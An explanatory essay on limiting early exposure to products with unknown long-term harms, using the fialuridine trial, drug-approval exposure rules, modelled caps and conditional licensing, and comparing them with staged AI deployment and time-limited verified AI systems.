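# Limiting early exposure when long-term harms are unknown: drug approval and the staged deployment of AI

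## Why limit exposure when nobody knows how long a harm takes to appear?

When a product's long-term effects are unknown, regulators or makers can limit early exposure. They let a small number of people use the product first, follow them for a stated time, and widen access as evidence comes in. Medicine relies on this heavily, because some drug harms appear years after the first dose and no trial before approval runs that long. Developers of artificial intelligence use a similar practice called staged deployment, in which they release a system to larger groups, or give it wider permissions, in steps. In both fields, someone has to decide how long to wait without knowing how long any harm would take to appear.

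### The fialuridine trial

In March 1993 doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a trial of fialuridine in patients with chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection that scars the liver. The only approved treatment, interferon, suppressed the virus in about a third of patients and had to be injected, while fialuridine could be taken by mouth. Fialuridine is a nucleoside analogue, a molecule that resembles the building blocks of DNA. When a virus copies itself, it takes up the drug in place of a real building block, and the copying stalls.

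Short courses of fialuridine had gone well. The fullest account is the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), an independent inquiry that the US government commissioned. In the preceding study, 24 patients took the drug for 28 days, six at each of four doses, and the investigators assessed each dose before trying the next. All 24 finished the course at full dose with mild side effects. The amount of virus in the blood fell by 70 to 95 percent in the three higher-dose groups, but it came back in most patients afterwards, which was the reason for trying a longer course.

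The new trial was to last 24 weeks. For the first eight, patients reported little trouble and their virus levels dropped steeply. From about the ninth week the side effects grew worse. On 22 June the investigators reviewed the trial with the sponsor, Eli Lilly, and decided to continue for another week because six of the ten longest-treated patients no longer had detectable virus. Three days later a patient who had stopped taking the drug 17 days earlier went into liver failure, and on 26 June the investigators stopped the trial. *Hepatic Failure and Lactic Acidosis Due to Fialuridine (FIAU)* (McKenzie, Fried and colleagues, 1995), the trial's report, records severe liver toxicity in seven of the 15 patients. Five of the seven died and two survived after liver transplants. Three more patients had mild liver damage.

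The damage continued after patients stopped taking the drug, and six of the seven became gravely ill in the weeks after the trial ended. This probably happened because cells build fialuridine into the DNA of their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Peltz and Glenn, in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, cite some evidence that human mitochondria have a transporter for the drug that mouse mitochondria lack, which would help explain why the harm did not appear in the animal studies.

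There had been one warning in people, but it was very hard to recognize. A 59-year-old man in the 28-day study died after a gallbladder operation, four months after his last dose. The investigators discussed his case at length with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and others, and did not attribute his death to fialuridine. The Institute of Medicine later called it the first unequivocal death from the drug. The short study had looked acceptable partly because he died after dosing had ended and had other illnesses that could explain his death.

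What kept the toll at five was the size of the trial. Only ten people had taken the drug for more than two months. The other five started in June, had less than a month of treatment, and showed no symptoms. (The comparison is not quite clean: four of those five had never taken fialuridine before, while all of the first ten had.)

The pace of enrolment is more open to criticism. The first ten patients all started between 23 March and 21 April, because the investigators already knew them from the earlier study. The Institute of Medicine noted that they entered "without the usual built-in delay for the observation of toxicity", so by the time one of them collapsed, the rest had already been exposed for a long time. The inquiry nonetheless found no negligence and doubted that any of its recommendations would have substantially changed the outcome. An NIH panel came to a similar view, but the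 FDA disagreed. According to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994), the FDA had formally warned the investigators and companies about reporting and protocol violations, and they might have proceeded more cautiously if those violations had not occurred.

The inquiry seems too doubtful that starting patients more slowly would have helped. If three patients had reached week 13 before anyone else started, the drug could have gravely harmed at most three people in that trial. But nobody in March 1993 had a reason to choose 13 weeks rather than four, and a four-week delay would not have revealed the harm.

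### Three different limits

Exposure means contact with a product that could cause harm. For drugs, one can count it in people, doses or time, and for AI also in running copies, actions or permissions. Latency is the time between exposure and the appearance of the harm it causes. In the NIH trial, the serious harm appeared roughly nine to thirteen weeks after the first dose. Follow-up is how long someone observes the exposed people or systems. Committed harm is harm that past exposure will cause but that has not yet appeared. For the six patients who fell gravely ill after 26 June, the harm was already committed on the day the trial stopped.

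An exposure cap limits how many people or systems come into contact with the product, or how long each of them does, until specified evidence is available. A hold period is the minimum time a stage lasts before anyone may widen exposure. The three quantities to set are therefore the number of people or systems exposed, the length of each one's exposure, and the length of the stage. They are easy to confuse, but they serve different purposes.

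Limiting how many people are exposed limits how many can be harmed, however long the harm takes to appear. If only ten patients take a drug, at most ten can die from it. How much harm a cap prevents, and how much people lose by going without the product, has to be calculated for each product.

Capping the length of each exposure protects people from harms that build up with the dose, but it also keeps investigators from seeing those harms. A thousand people taking a drug for one month and a hundred taking it for ten months both provide 1,000 person-months of experience, but only the smaller group can reveal a harm that requires nine weeks of dosing. The 28-day limit in the earlier fialuridine study was reasonable, since the animal data did not support a longer course, but the study's result was reassuring partly because of that limit.

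A hold period helps only if it lasts longer than the harm takes to appear and someone keeps monitoring throughout. If a harm takes five years to appear, a three-month hold delays wider exposure by three months and reveals nothing about the harm.

### How short the evidence is at approval

Fialuridine never reached the market. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) sets out the usual expectations for drugs that do. It is the European text of ICH E1, a guideline that regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan agreed on. The guideline covers drugs that people will take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening.

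| Patients before approval | Time on the drug | What a group of this size can show |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in all | Any, including short courses | Common early events; not those rarer than about 1 in 1,000 |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | Delayed events that affect roughly 0.5 to 5 percent of patients |
| 100 | One year | If no serious event occurs, a true one-year rate probably no higher than 3 percent |

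The 3 percent in the last row follows from a calculation. If a drug seriously harms a fraction *p* of its users within a year, the chance that none of 100 users is seriously harmed in that time is (1 − *p*)^100. For *p* = 3 percent this is about 5 percent, so a year without serious harm makes a rate that high unlikely. But a drug that seriously harms 1 percent of its users within a year would still have about a 37 percent chance of harming nobody in the one-year group. And if a harm first appears in the thirteenth month, the one-year group will show no sign of it, however common it is.

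ICH E1 accepts this because the available information suggested that most adverse events first occur within the first few months of treatment, though it concedes that the information was incomplete. It also asks for more patients or longer studies where animal data, related drugs or the drug's own pharmacology point to late harms. That exception depends on someone suspecting the harm beforehand. Animal studies of fialuridine, for example, predicted neither the kind nor the severity of its toxicity.

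In practice, companies have stayed close to these minimums. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, reviewed the public assessment reports for all 200 new medicines that the European Union approved centrally from 2000 to 2010. Companies had tested the median standard medicine on 1,708 people and the median orphan medicine, which treats a rare disease, on 438. About 80 percent of the 84 standard medicines for chronic use met the guideline's figures, but for 49 of the 84 (58 percent), fewer than 1,000 people had taken the drug for a year.

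Duijnhoven and colleagues judged the guideline's long-term groups too small and proposed 1,000 to 1,500 patients instead. Even groups of that size would miss many harms. Their example is rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that a later analysis of trials linked to a 43 percent increase in the odds of a heart attack. Because heart attacks were uncommon in those trials (about 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison groups), a trial would have needed some 60,000 participants to detect the difference reliably. They accepted that trials this large are hardly feasible before approval, and that requiring more patients would delay new medicines.

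*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026), an update of the earlier study, gives little sign that practice has changed. It examined 498 medicines from 2011 to 2023 and found that a median of 1,787 people had been studied before approval for non-orphan medicines and 333 for orphan ones. Only 54 percent of non-orphan medicines for chronic use met the six-month standard, compared with 82 percent in the earlier study. Much of that drop may reflect reporting, since the assessment reports gave no usable six-month figure for 37 percent of the medicines, up from 7 percent. The guideline has not been updated since 1995.

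So when a new drug for long-term use first reaches patients outside trials, perhaps a few hundred people have taken it for a full year, and almost none have taken it into a fifth year. Regulators know this, and much of what they do after approval is meant to make up for the missing evidence.

### Proofs that stop at a date

We can sometimes prove things about software that we could never prove about a liver, so we might hope to rule out delayed harms from AI without waiting to see whether they appear. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed proposal for using proof in this way. It argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. Testers may miss the serious failures. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its public release.

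"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" describes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the outside world, including how uncertain that description is. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. One of the paper's examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help to make a pathogen, and the verifier must show that the risk from any accepted sequence stays below a set bound.

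This is a research programme, and its proponents acknowledge that all three parts are hard to build for systems that operate in open-ended settings. If someone does build them, how far into the future does the guarantee reach?

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in a footnote, in which a specification covers *n* steps of operation and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the model, the system will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at one in ten thousand, the guarantee is about 90 percent over 1,000 steps and about 37 percent over 10,000. These are lower bounds, so the system may do much better, but the guarantee weakens as the period grows, even if the proof is flawless.

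The proof does not cover anything after step *n*. The same theorem holds for a system that behaves well forever and for one that breaks the specification at step *n* + 1. A system's verified horizon is the length of operation over which someone has tested or proved its safety. It plays the same role as the one-year group in a drug application.

A proof can cover an unlimited period, because a system that starts in a safe state stays safe indefinitely if no action open to it can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. This argument works well for a controller in a known environment. For a system that deals with people and markets, it holds only as long as the world model stays accurate, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves advise assuming that conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. They mention that human drivers may become more aggressive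 around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A million safe test miles driven before that change would be little evidence of safety after it.

Their practical answer is to deploy the system for a finite period. If it doesn't pass verification again by the end of that period, it must shut down or move to a safe mode. This caps the length of exposure, much like a prescription that lapses unless a doctor renews it. It also makes verification easier, because it is easier to prove things about a shorter period.

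However, harm from an AI system may appear after the system is shut down at the end of the verified horizon, as harm from fialuridine did after patients stopped taking their tablets. Shutting the system down does not withdraw the code it has written or the decisions people have made on its advice. In principle, the definition of guaranteed safe AI covers these later harms, because it requires the world model to include all future effects that bear on the specification. But a specification that covers only the first *n* steps leaves them out.

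When a drug or an AI system is released, the evidence about it covers a shorter period than the use that follows. Limiting exposure does not by itself extend that evidence, but it reduces the damage from a mistake while more evidence accumulates, provided that the harm appears before the limit is lifted and someone is still looking for it.

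## How much harm does a cap on exposure avert, and what does it cost?

People excluded by a cap on exposure avoid any harm the product would have done them, but they also miss any benefit. A hypothetical drug with round numbers illustrates how large each effect can be.

On the day the drug goes on sale, 1,000 people start taking it. After that, the number who have ever taken it doubles every six months. The drug seriously harms one user in 1,000, exactly 24 months after the first dose, and stopping early does not prevent the harm. Nobody knows this in advance. Doctors stop prescribing the drug when the expected number of visible cases reaches three.

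### Committed harm when use is growing

After *t* months, 1,000 × 2^(*t*/6) people have taken the drug. Only those who started at least 24 months ago can show the harm, so the first case is expected at month 24, among the original 1,000 users. Three cases are expected once 3,000 people have reached 24 months since starting. The 3,000th person started at about month 9.5, so the harm is recognized at month 33.5.

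Use doubles four times in the 24 months between those dates, so 3,000 × 16 = 48,000 people have taken the drug by month 33.5. At a rate of one in 1,000, it will harm 48 of them. Three of these cases have already appeared. The other 45 are committed harm, which stopping sales will not prevent.

The same steps work for other numbers. If the risk per person is *p*, the latency is *L* months, use doubles every *d* months and recognition takes *c* cases, then

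people exposed at recognition = (*c*/*p*) × 2^(*L*/*d*)

people harmed in all = *c* × 2^(*L*/*d*)

The first line is the number of people whose harm could already have shown, multiplied by the growth in use since they started. The second line does not contain *p* because a rarer harm takes longer to notice, and the extra users in the meantime exactly offset the lower risk. If our drug harmed one user in 10,000, the harm would be recognized at about month 53, with 480,000 people exposed, and the total harmed would still be 48. That total depends on how the latency compares with the doubling time.

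| Latency | Harmed in all if use doubles every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 months | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| 24 months | 768 | 48 | 12 |
| 36 months | 12,288 | 192 | 24 |

The largest figure is not realistic for a one-in-1,000 harm, since it would take 12 million users and growth would probably slow before then.

Epidemiologists face the same problem early in an outbreak, when deaths lag behind infections. *A Method for Estimating the Number of Infections* (Brännström, Sjödin and Rocklöv, 2022) starts from the same formula, with deaths in place of cases and the time from infection to death in place of latency. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) describes the error caused by ignoring this lag. If reports of deaths trail reports of cases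 by three weeks and the epidemic doubles every two weeks, dividing deaths by cases understates the fatality risk by a factor of about 2.8.

For our drug the error would be much larger. At month 33.5, dividing three cases by 48,000 users would put the risk at one in 16,000, 16 times too low. The simplest correction is to count only people who have been followed for long enough, which here gives three in 3,000. Lipsitch and colleagues point out that this can leave very few people to count early on.

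### Where the simple model goes wrong

Real latencies vary from person to person, which usually helps because early cases give warning sooner than the average latency would suggest. In an example from Brännström and colleagues, deaths come 21 days after infection on average, with a standard deviation of eight days, and infections double every four days. Treating every delay as exactly 21 days makes the estimate of infections about twice as high as it should be.

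The difference can be larger than that. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* gives a formula for delays that follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common. If the mean delay is *T* and the growth rate is *r*, the visible share of all eventual deaths is 1/(1 + *rT*). For a drug harm with a mean latency of 24 months and use that doubles every six months, that share is about 27 percent. Three visible cases would then mean about 11 people harmed in all instead of 48, and the three cases would appear at around month 21.

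However, an exponential distribution is an optimistic assumption for a delayed harm, because if the damage takes at least two years to build up in everyone, there are no early cases to give a warning. The formula worked well on data from the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, where the corrected estimate for 27 March was 18.1 percent (with a wide interval, from 10.5 to 28.1) and the final figure was 17.2 percent. But the correction requires knowing how long the delays are, which nobody knows for a new drug's unknown harm.

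The third case may also come late by chance. By the time three cases are expected, there is about a 42 percent chance that fewer than three have appeared. If the third case comes six months late, 96,000 people will have taken the drug, and it will harm 96 of them.

The assumption that doctors stop at three cases is probably the least realistic part of the example. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked up when someone first reported the reaction that led to each product's withdrawal. The median time from that report to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Faster first reports were not associated with faster withdrawals.

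These figures do not show how long regulators took to act once the evidence was convincing. A first report is often a single case that could have another explanation, and regulators can add warnings long before a withdrawal. But case reports were the best evidence available for 71 percent of the withdrawals, so most of the delays did not end with a large, conclusive study. In our example, one extra year before doctors stop means two more doublings, which raises the total harmed from 48 to 192.

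### What a cap of 5,000 changes

Suppose the regulator lets only 5,000 people take the drug until the evidence is available. The number of users reaches that limit just before month 14 and stays there. The first 3,000 users started on the same dates as before, so the three cases are still due at month 33.5. By then only 5,000 people have taken the drug, and it will harm five of them, 43 fewer than without the cap.

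The cap limits the harm even if no one recognises it promptly. If doctors miss the pattern for another year, the total rises to 192 without a cap but stays at five with one. Given how long withdrawals have taken, this seems to be the best argument for limiting how many people are exposed instead of relying on monitoring alone.

Under this cap, 43,000 people who would have taken the drug by month 33.5 go without it. If the drug prevents one serious event for every 500 people treated, 86 events happen that it would have prevented. That is twice the number of harms the cap averts, so if the two kinds of event are equally serious, this cap does more harm than it prevents.

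This is true even though the drug does cause harm. It causes one serious event per 1,000 users but prevents two, so stopping at the third case would also be a mistake. A regulator who counted only the 43 averted harms would get both decisions wrong.

The figure of 86 assumes that the 43,000 people lose the whole benefit, as they would if they needed a single course of treatment at a particular time. If the benefit builds up with time on the drug, they lose less. On average, they would have started 6.4 months before month 33.5, so together they miss about 22,900 years of treatment. At one event prevented per 500 years, that treatment would have prevented about 46 events, close to the 43 harms averted. The benefit lost to a cap therefore depends a good deal on whether the patients can wait.

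### Finding the break-even

A regulator choosing a cap does not know whether the drug is harmful. Let *q* be the probability, judged before the evidence comes in, that it causes the one-in-1,000 harm. Let *b* be the chance that it prevents a serious event in a given patient, and *w* the seriousness of the harm relative to that event. Assume also that the cap ends at month 33.5 whatever happens, with the regulator either withdrawing the drug or opening it to everyone. Keeping one person out then averts *q* × *p* × *w* of expected harm and costs *b* of expected benefit, so the cap comes out ahead if

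*q* × *p* × *w* > *b*

With harm and benefit equally serious (*w* = 1), the results are as follows.

| Probability that the drug is harmful | Expected harms averted by the cap | Break-even benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 43 | 1 event prevented per 1,000 treated |
| 50 percent | 21.5 | 1 per 2,000 |
| 10 percent | 4.3 | 1 per 10,000 |
| 1 percent | 0.43 | 1 per 100,000 |

The cap does more good than harm only if the drug's benefit is smaller than the figure in the last column. If the drug prevents one event per 500 people treated, and the harm is as serious as that event, the cap is not justified at any probability of harm. If the harm is death and the benefit is avoiding a short hospital stay, a death might reasonably be given 20 times the weight of a hospital stay, and the cap would then break even at a 10 percent probability of harm.

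Caps therefore suit products with modest or uncertain benefits much better than drugs for people who are otherwise likely to die soon. Consistent with this, ICH E1 allows for larger safety studies when a drug's benefit is small, when only a fraction of patients will benefit (as with some preventive drugs for healthy people), or when the trials measured only a stand-in for the outcome that matters.

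The figure of 43,000 people cancels out of the break-even formula because each person adds the same expected harm and the same expected benefit. The formula therefore can't determine how many people to admit. Used alone, it implies that the regulator should admit everyone if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and nobody if the harm is greater.

The reason to give a few people a drug that is expected to do more harm than good is to find out whether it actually does. Suppose a drug prevents one serious event per 10,000 people treated but has an even chance of causing the equally serious one-in-1,000 harm. If it turned out to be safe, another 450,000 people would take it after month 33.5, and it would prevent 45 events among them. Because the drug has only an even chance of being safe, the expected gain is half that, or 22.5 events prevented.

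Without a cap, 48,000 people are exposed early, with an expected net loss of 19.2 events, which leaves a gain of 3.3. With the cap, 5,000 people are exposed early, the expected loss is two events, and the gain is 20.5. If the drug is never released, the gain is zero.

In that comparison the cap does not slow learning, because the first 3,000 people start on the same dates either way. A cap of 1,000 would be different. It would produce only one expected case, with a 37 percent chance of none at all. (Economic models of gradual adoption deal with the more general problem, in which fewer users also means slower learning.)

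### Setting a cap without a probability

Often nobody can justify a figure for *q*. *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) proposes a way to choose how many people to treat that requires only the drug's best and worst plausible results.

His rule, minimax regret, looks at how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. Let α be the average outcome under the existing treatment, and suppose that the new drug's average outcome lies somewhere between β_L and β_U, with α in between. If a fraction δ of patients gets the new drug and it turns out as bad as possible, the regret is (α − β_L) × δ. If it turns out as good as possible, the regret is (β_U − α) × (1 − δ), because too few people received it. The first amount rises with δ and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

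δ = (β_U − α) / (β_U − β_L)

Suppose a drug prevents one event per 2,000 patients but might also cause an equally serious harm in one per 1,000. Compared with no treatment, its net effect per 1,000 patients could range from a benefit of half an event to a harm of the same size. The rule gives the drug to half of the patients.

Manski works through an invented treatment for a life-threatening disease, in which the outcome is how many of the next five years a patient survives. Patients on the existing treatment average 3.5 years. At first nobody knows anything about the new one, so its average could be anywhere from zero to five, and the rule gives it to 30 percent of patients. As each year's death rate comes in, the range narrows and later groups of patients receive the drug in shares of 28, 35, 50, 98 and finally 100 percent. (The share dips after the first year even though the new drug had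 half as many deaths as the old one. The rule takes account only of what remains possible, and a perfect result no longer was.)

Manski proposes that the FDA issue licences that let a company sell up to a set quantity of a drug over a set period, while trials run long enough to measure the outcomes that matter. The agency would adjust the limit as results came in. Manski (2009) argues that the longer studies could limit problems like those with Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

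The rule has a serious weakness as a way to set a first cap, because it gives full weight to the extremes, however unlikely, and its answer changes with the extremes someone chooses. Thirty percent of patients is also a very large group to treat on no evidence. For a disease with 100,000 patients, it would be 30,000 people, six times the cap in our example. Manski's proposal reduces these problems by keeping the early trials, which would narrow the range between the extremes before any sales.

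Any cap also means that some patients get the drug while others in the same condition don't. Ideally, Manski would choose who gets it at random, which is fair in that everyone has the same chance, and makes the results easier to interpret. His version for the FDA drops random selection, so who gets the drug depends on prices, insurers and doctors.

### What 5,000 people can fail to show

If nobody among *n* people comes to harm, the true risk is probably no higher than 3/*n*. This is the calculation behind the 3 percent limit for 100 patients in ICH E1. If nothing goes wrong among the 5,000, it gives a limit of 0.06 percent.

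This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to doctors and surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, and notes that it works for groups of more than 30.

If none of 5,000 people comes to harm, the upper limit on the risk is 3/5,000, or one in 1,667. In our example, we would not have that result until month 38, when the last of the 5,000 passes 24 months on the drug. At month 33.5, only 3,000 people have been on the drug that long, and if none of them has come to harm, the limit is one in 1,000. We would expect a risk of one in 1,000 to have produced three cases by then, so seeing none is fairly good evidence that the risk is lower.

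Rarer harms can easily go undetected under a cap. If the drug harms one user in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among 5,000 people is only 39 percent, no matter how long the follow-up lasts. The other 61 percent of the time, no case appears and the regulator lifts the cap. If a million people then take the drug, it harms about 100 of them. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case would require a cap of about 30,000 people.

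The limit is weaker still for smaller groups within the 5,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to how drug-safety specialists weigh evidence, notes that the rule applies to subgroups by age or sex. If 250 of the 5,000 are over 75 and none of them is harmed, the risk at that age could be as high as one in 83.

The same guide notes that using the rule for product labels can make a reaction look far more common than it is. When a reaction appears only after a drug is on the market, companies should, under regulatory guidance, estimate its frequency from the number of trial patients who did not have it. If none of 1,500 patients had the reaction, the rule gives an upper limit of one in 500, the highest risk consistent with the evidence, even if the reaction affects only one in a million.

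This calculation assumes that doctors can recognise which cases the drug caused. If the harm is a heart attack and 1 percent of these patients would have had one anyway, the 5,000 will have about 50 without the drug and 55 with it. Chance alone moves the count up or down by about seven, so the five extra cases would not stand out. The calculation also assumes that one user's outcome is independent of another's, which may not be true when people use copies of the same AI model.

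### When nobody knows the latency

The example assumed a latency of exactly 24 months, but a real regulator would not know the latency. Suppose experts think 60 percent of the serious harms a new drug might cause would appear within six months, another 25 percent between six months and two years, and the rest later. A six-month hold could then reveal at most 60 percent of them, and a two-year hold at most 85 percent. In general, a hold of length *T* can reveal only harms that have a latency below *T* and are common enough to show up in the group.

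Early reports are a poor guide to that share. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, explain that the data omit patients who will develop a reaction after the date of the analysis. Twelve months after a drug's launch, every reaction on file has a latency of less than 12 months, even if the drug's typical latency is five years. Statistical methods can partly correct for this, but they need an assumption about the shape of the latency distribution beyond the period observed so far.

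Past withdrawals suggest that a hold would often have to be very long. For 31 percent of the withdrawn drugs launched after 1960 that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, the reaction that led to withdrawal was first reported at least five years after launch. Some of that delay came from slow recognition rather than latency, and closer follow-up would have shortened it.

A cap on use still helps when it is too short to reveal anything, because it limits how many people are exposed while it lasts. Its effect after that depends on how fast use then grows. Suppose the regulator in our example holds use at 5,000 for only six months and lifts the cap at about month 20, before any case has appeared. If use resumes doubling from 5,000, it stays six months behind where it would have been, while the first users' two years continue to run. At month 33.5, 24,000 people have taken the drug instead of 48,000,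 and the number harmed is 24 instead of 48.

But if the people who were waiting all start at once when the cap lifts, use jumps to 10,000 and reaches 48,000 by month 33.5, just as it would have with no cap. The cap has then averted no harm, and some patients have waited up to six months for treatment. It could even increase harm if doctors took the six months without apparent problems as a sign of safety and prescribed the drug faster than they otherwise would have.

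Keeping the cap in place for much longer avoids this, but the benefit lost grows as quickly as use would have grown. If the regulator, worried about a harm that takes five years to appear, had held use at 5,000 people until month 60, about a million people who would have taken the drug by then would have gone without it. If the drug prevents one serious event for every 500 people treated, about 2,000 events would have occurred that it could have prevented.

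## How are drugs licensed before their long-run effects are known?

For serious diseases, regulators tend to license a promising drug on incomplete evidence and require the company to supply the rest later. The United States, the European Union and Japan each have a version of this process, called conditional approval. In all three, the later evidence is mainly about whether the drug works. Regulators rarely restrict a promising drug to a few thousand patients for five years, and few conditional approvals limit how many patients may take the drug while the remaining evidence is collected.

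### Accelerated approval in the United States

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, after HIV activists had argued that dying patients could not wait for complete evidence. To qualify, a drug must treat a serious condition with an unmet medical need, meaning roughly that existing treatments are absent or inadequate. It must also improve a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory result or a scan that stands in for how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. Trials that use surrogates finish sooner, because a tumour may shrink within weeks but a difference in survival can take years to measure. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) note in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that these trials also tend to be small and often have no control group.

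In return for the early licence, the company must run confirmatory trials. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* covers 38 drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017. These drugs had 52 confirmatory trials between them, and the FDA allowed a median of 49 months to complete them. The FDA converts the licence to a regular one if the trials confirm the benefit, and can withdraw it if they do not or if the company fails to run them.

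Withdrawal could be very slow. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for about four years after its confirmatory trial failed. The FDA approved it in 2011 because a trial had found that women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks, which was a surrogate for the health of the babies. In 2019 the confirmatory trial, in about 1,700 women, found neither fewer premature births nor healthier babies. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, the company contested it, and the agency ended the approval only in April 2023.

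In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Congress also required companies to report on the trial's progress every six months and gave the FDA a shorter procedure for withdrawing a drug. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA proposed that a trial should generally count as under way only once it has started enrolling patients and has a realistic completion date. An early start matters because recruitment gets harder when patients can get the drug on prescription. None of these measures limits how many people take the drug while the trial runs.

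### Conditional marketing authorisation in the European Union

The European Union has granted conditional marketing authorisations since 2006. They are available for drugs that treat seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, treat rare diseases, or are needed in public emergencies. According to *The Iterative Development of Medicines* (Nicotera, Sferrazza et al., 2019), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) must first establish that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, and that the drug addresses an unmet need. The company must also be likely to supply complete data later, and the gain to public health from having the drug now must outweigh the risk from the missing data.

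The licence then carries specific obligations, usually to finish or start particular studies. It lasts one year, and the company has to apply for renewal every year until the data are complete and the licence becomes a standard one. (A separate route, authorisation under exceptional circumstances, covers drugs for which complete data will never be possible, for example because too few people have the disease.)

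If a licence expires unless renewed, a regulator who is unsure about the drug can let it lapse. This looks like a strong safeguard, but for a long time regulators did not use it. Nicotera and colleagues counted 30 conditional authorisations over ten years, none of which the authorities had revoked or suspended. They took this as a sign that the route helps patients get medicines sooner, but it could also mean that regulators find it hard to take a drug away.

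A more recent case suggests that withdrawing a licence is hard. In September 2023 EMA's scientific committee recommended against renewing the licence of Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because later studies had not confirmed that it worked. The company appealed, and the European Commission asked the committee to look again. The licence ended in March 2025, more than ten years after it began.

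Companies have also used the route as a fallback. EMA's *Adaptive Pathways Workshop*, the report of a December 2016 meeting, gives the view of Tomas Salmonson, then the committee's chair. He said many conditional authorisations came from late requests, which companies made once it was clear they would not get a standard licence. In those cases nobody had designed the early trials with the later ones in mind.

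### Time-limited approval in Japan

Since 2014 Japan has had a special licensing route for regenerative medical products (cell therapies, engineered tissues and gene therapies). These products are hard to test in large trials because there are often few patients and living cells vary from batch to batch. A company must show that its product is acceptably safe and that early data suggest a benefit. It then receives a licence for up to seven years, with conditions on the evidence it must collect. The licence lapses unless the company applies again with fuller data before the term ends.

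The Japanese deadline is therefore much later than the first European one, but it is harder to pass by default because the company needs a new approval rather than a renewal. Two of the early products failed at this stage in 2024. The maker of Collategene, a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by poor circulation, withdrew its application for full approval. HeartSheet, a sheet of muscle cells that surgeons attach to a failing heart, had been licensed since 2015 when a government panel judged that it had not been shown to work.

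### How many people take the drug in the meantime

A conditional licence states which patients a drug is for, but does not itself cap how many of them can receive it. Anyone who fits the description can usually have the drug. Regulators can separately restrict distribution so that only certified doctors, pharmacies or sites may supply it, but most conditional approvals don't include this restriction.

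Naci and colleagues give the best estimate of how many people are affected. They looked at 90 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020 (the same drug can count separately for different types of cancer). They estimated that about 178,700 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, took a drug for one of those uses before the FDA confirmed or withdrew the approval for that use. About 30,400 of them, or 17 percent, took a drug for a use that later lost its approval.

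That is roughly 2,000 Medicare patients per use, fewer than the 5,000 in the previous section's hypothetical cap. But no regulator set the number at 2,000. The average was probably low because indications were narrow and some cancers are rare, and the number of patients varied widely between drugs. If a drug for a common disease received accelerated approval, nothing similar would limit how many patients took it.

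The early access also did a great deal of good, though very unevenly. Naci and colleagues estimate that it gained patients about 76,000 years of life, 68 percent of them from three approvals: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for a common form of lung cancer. About 55 percent of the patients took drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, ranging from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

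These figures are modelled. The researchers inferred which patients took which drugs from one insurer's claims. When a prescription could have been for several uses, they counted it towards the use that extended survival, which probably overstates the benefit of early access a little. The figures still suggest that capping patient numbers would have lost the most benefit with the few drugs that turned out best, and nobody could have known for certain in advance which drugs those were.

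A confirmatory trial with a control group can reveal a late increase in something common, such as heart attacks, that doctors' reports might miss because the extra cases would not stand out among ordinary patients. But companies design these trials to measure benefit, and the trials may end long before a late harm could appear. Among the 38 drugs from 2012 to 2017, the confirmatory trials completed by 2020 took a median of 16 months. A trial of that length would miss the two-year harm in the earlier example unless the investigators kept following its patients.

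### Whether companies supply the missing evidence

They often do, but late, and the evidence is often weaker than the word "confirmatory" implies. By the end of 2020, the FDA had converted 22 of those 38 approvals to regular ones. For nine of the other 16, the companies had not completed the confirmatory trials, and for three more they had completed or stopped the trials without reporting results. Naci and colleagues cite a finding that nearly half of the uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial, partly because some of those approvals were recent.

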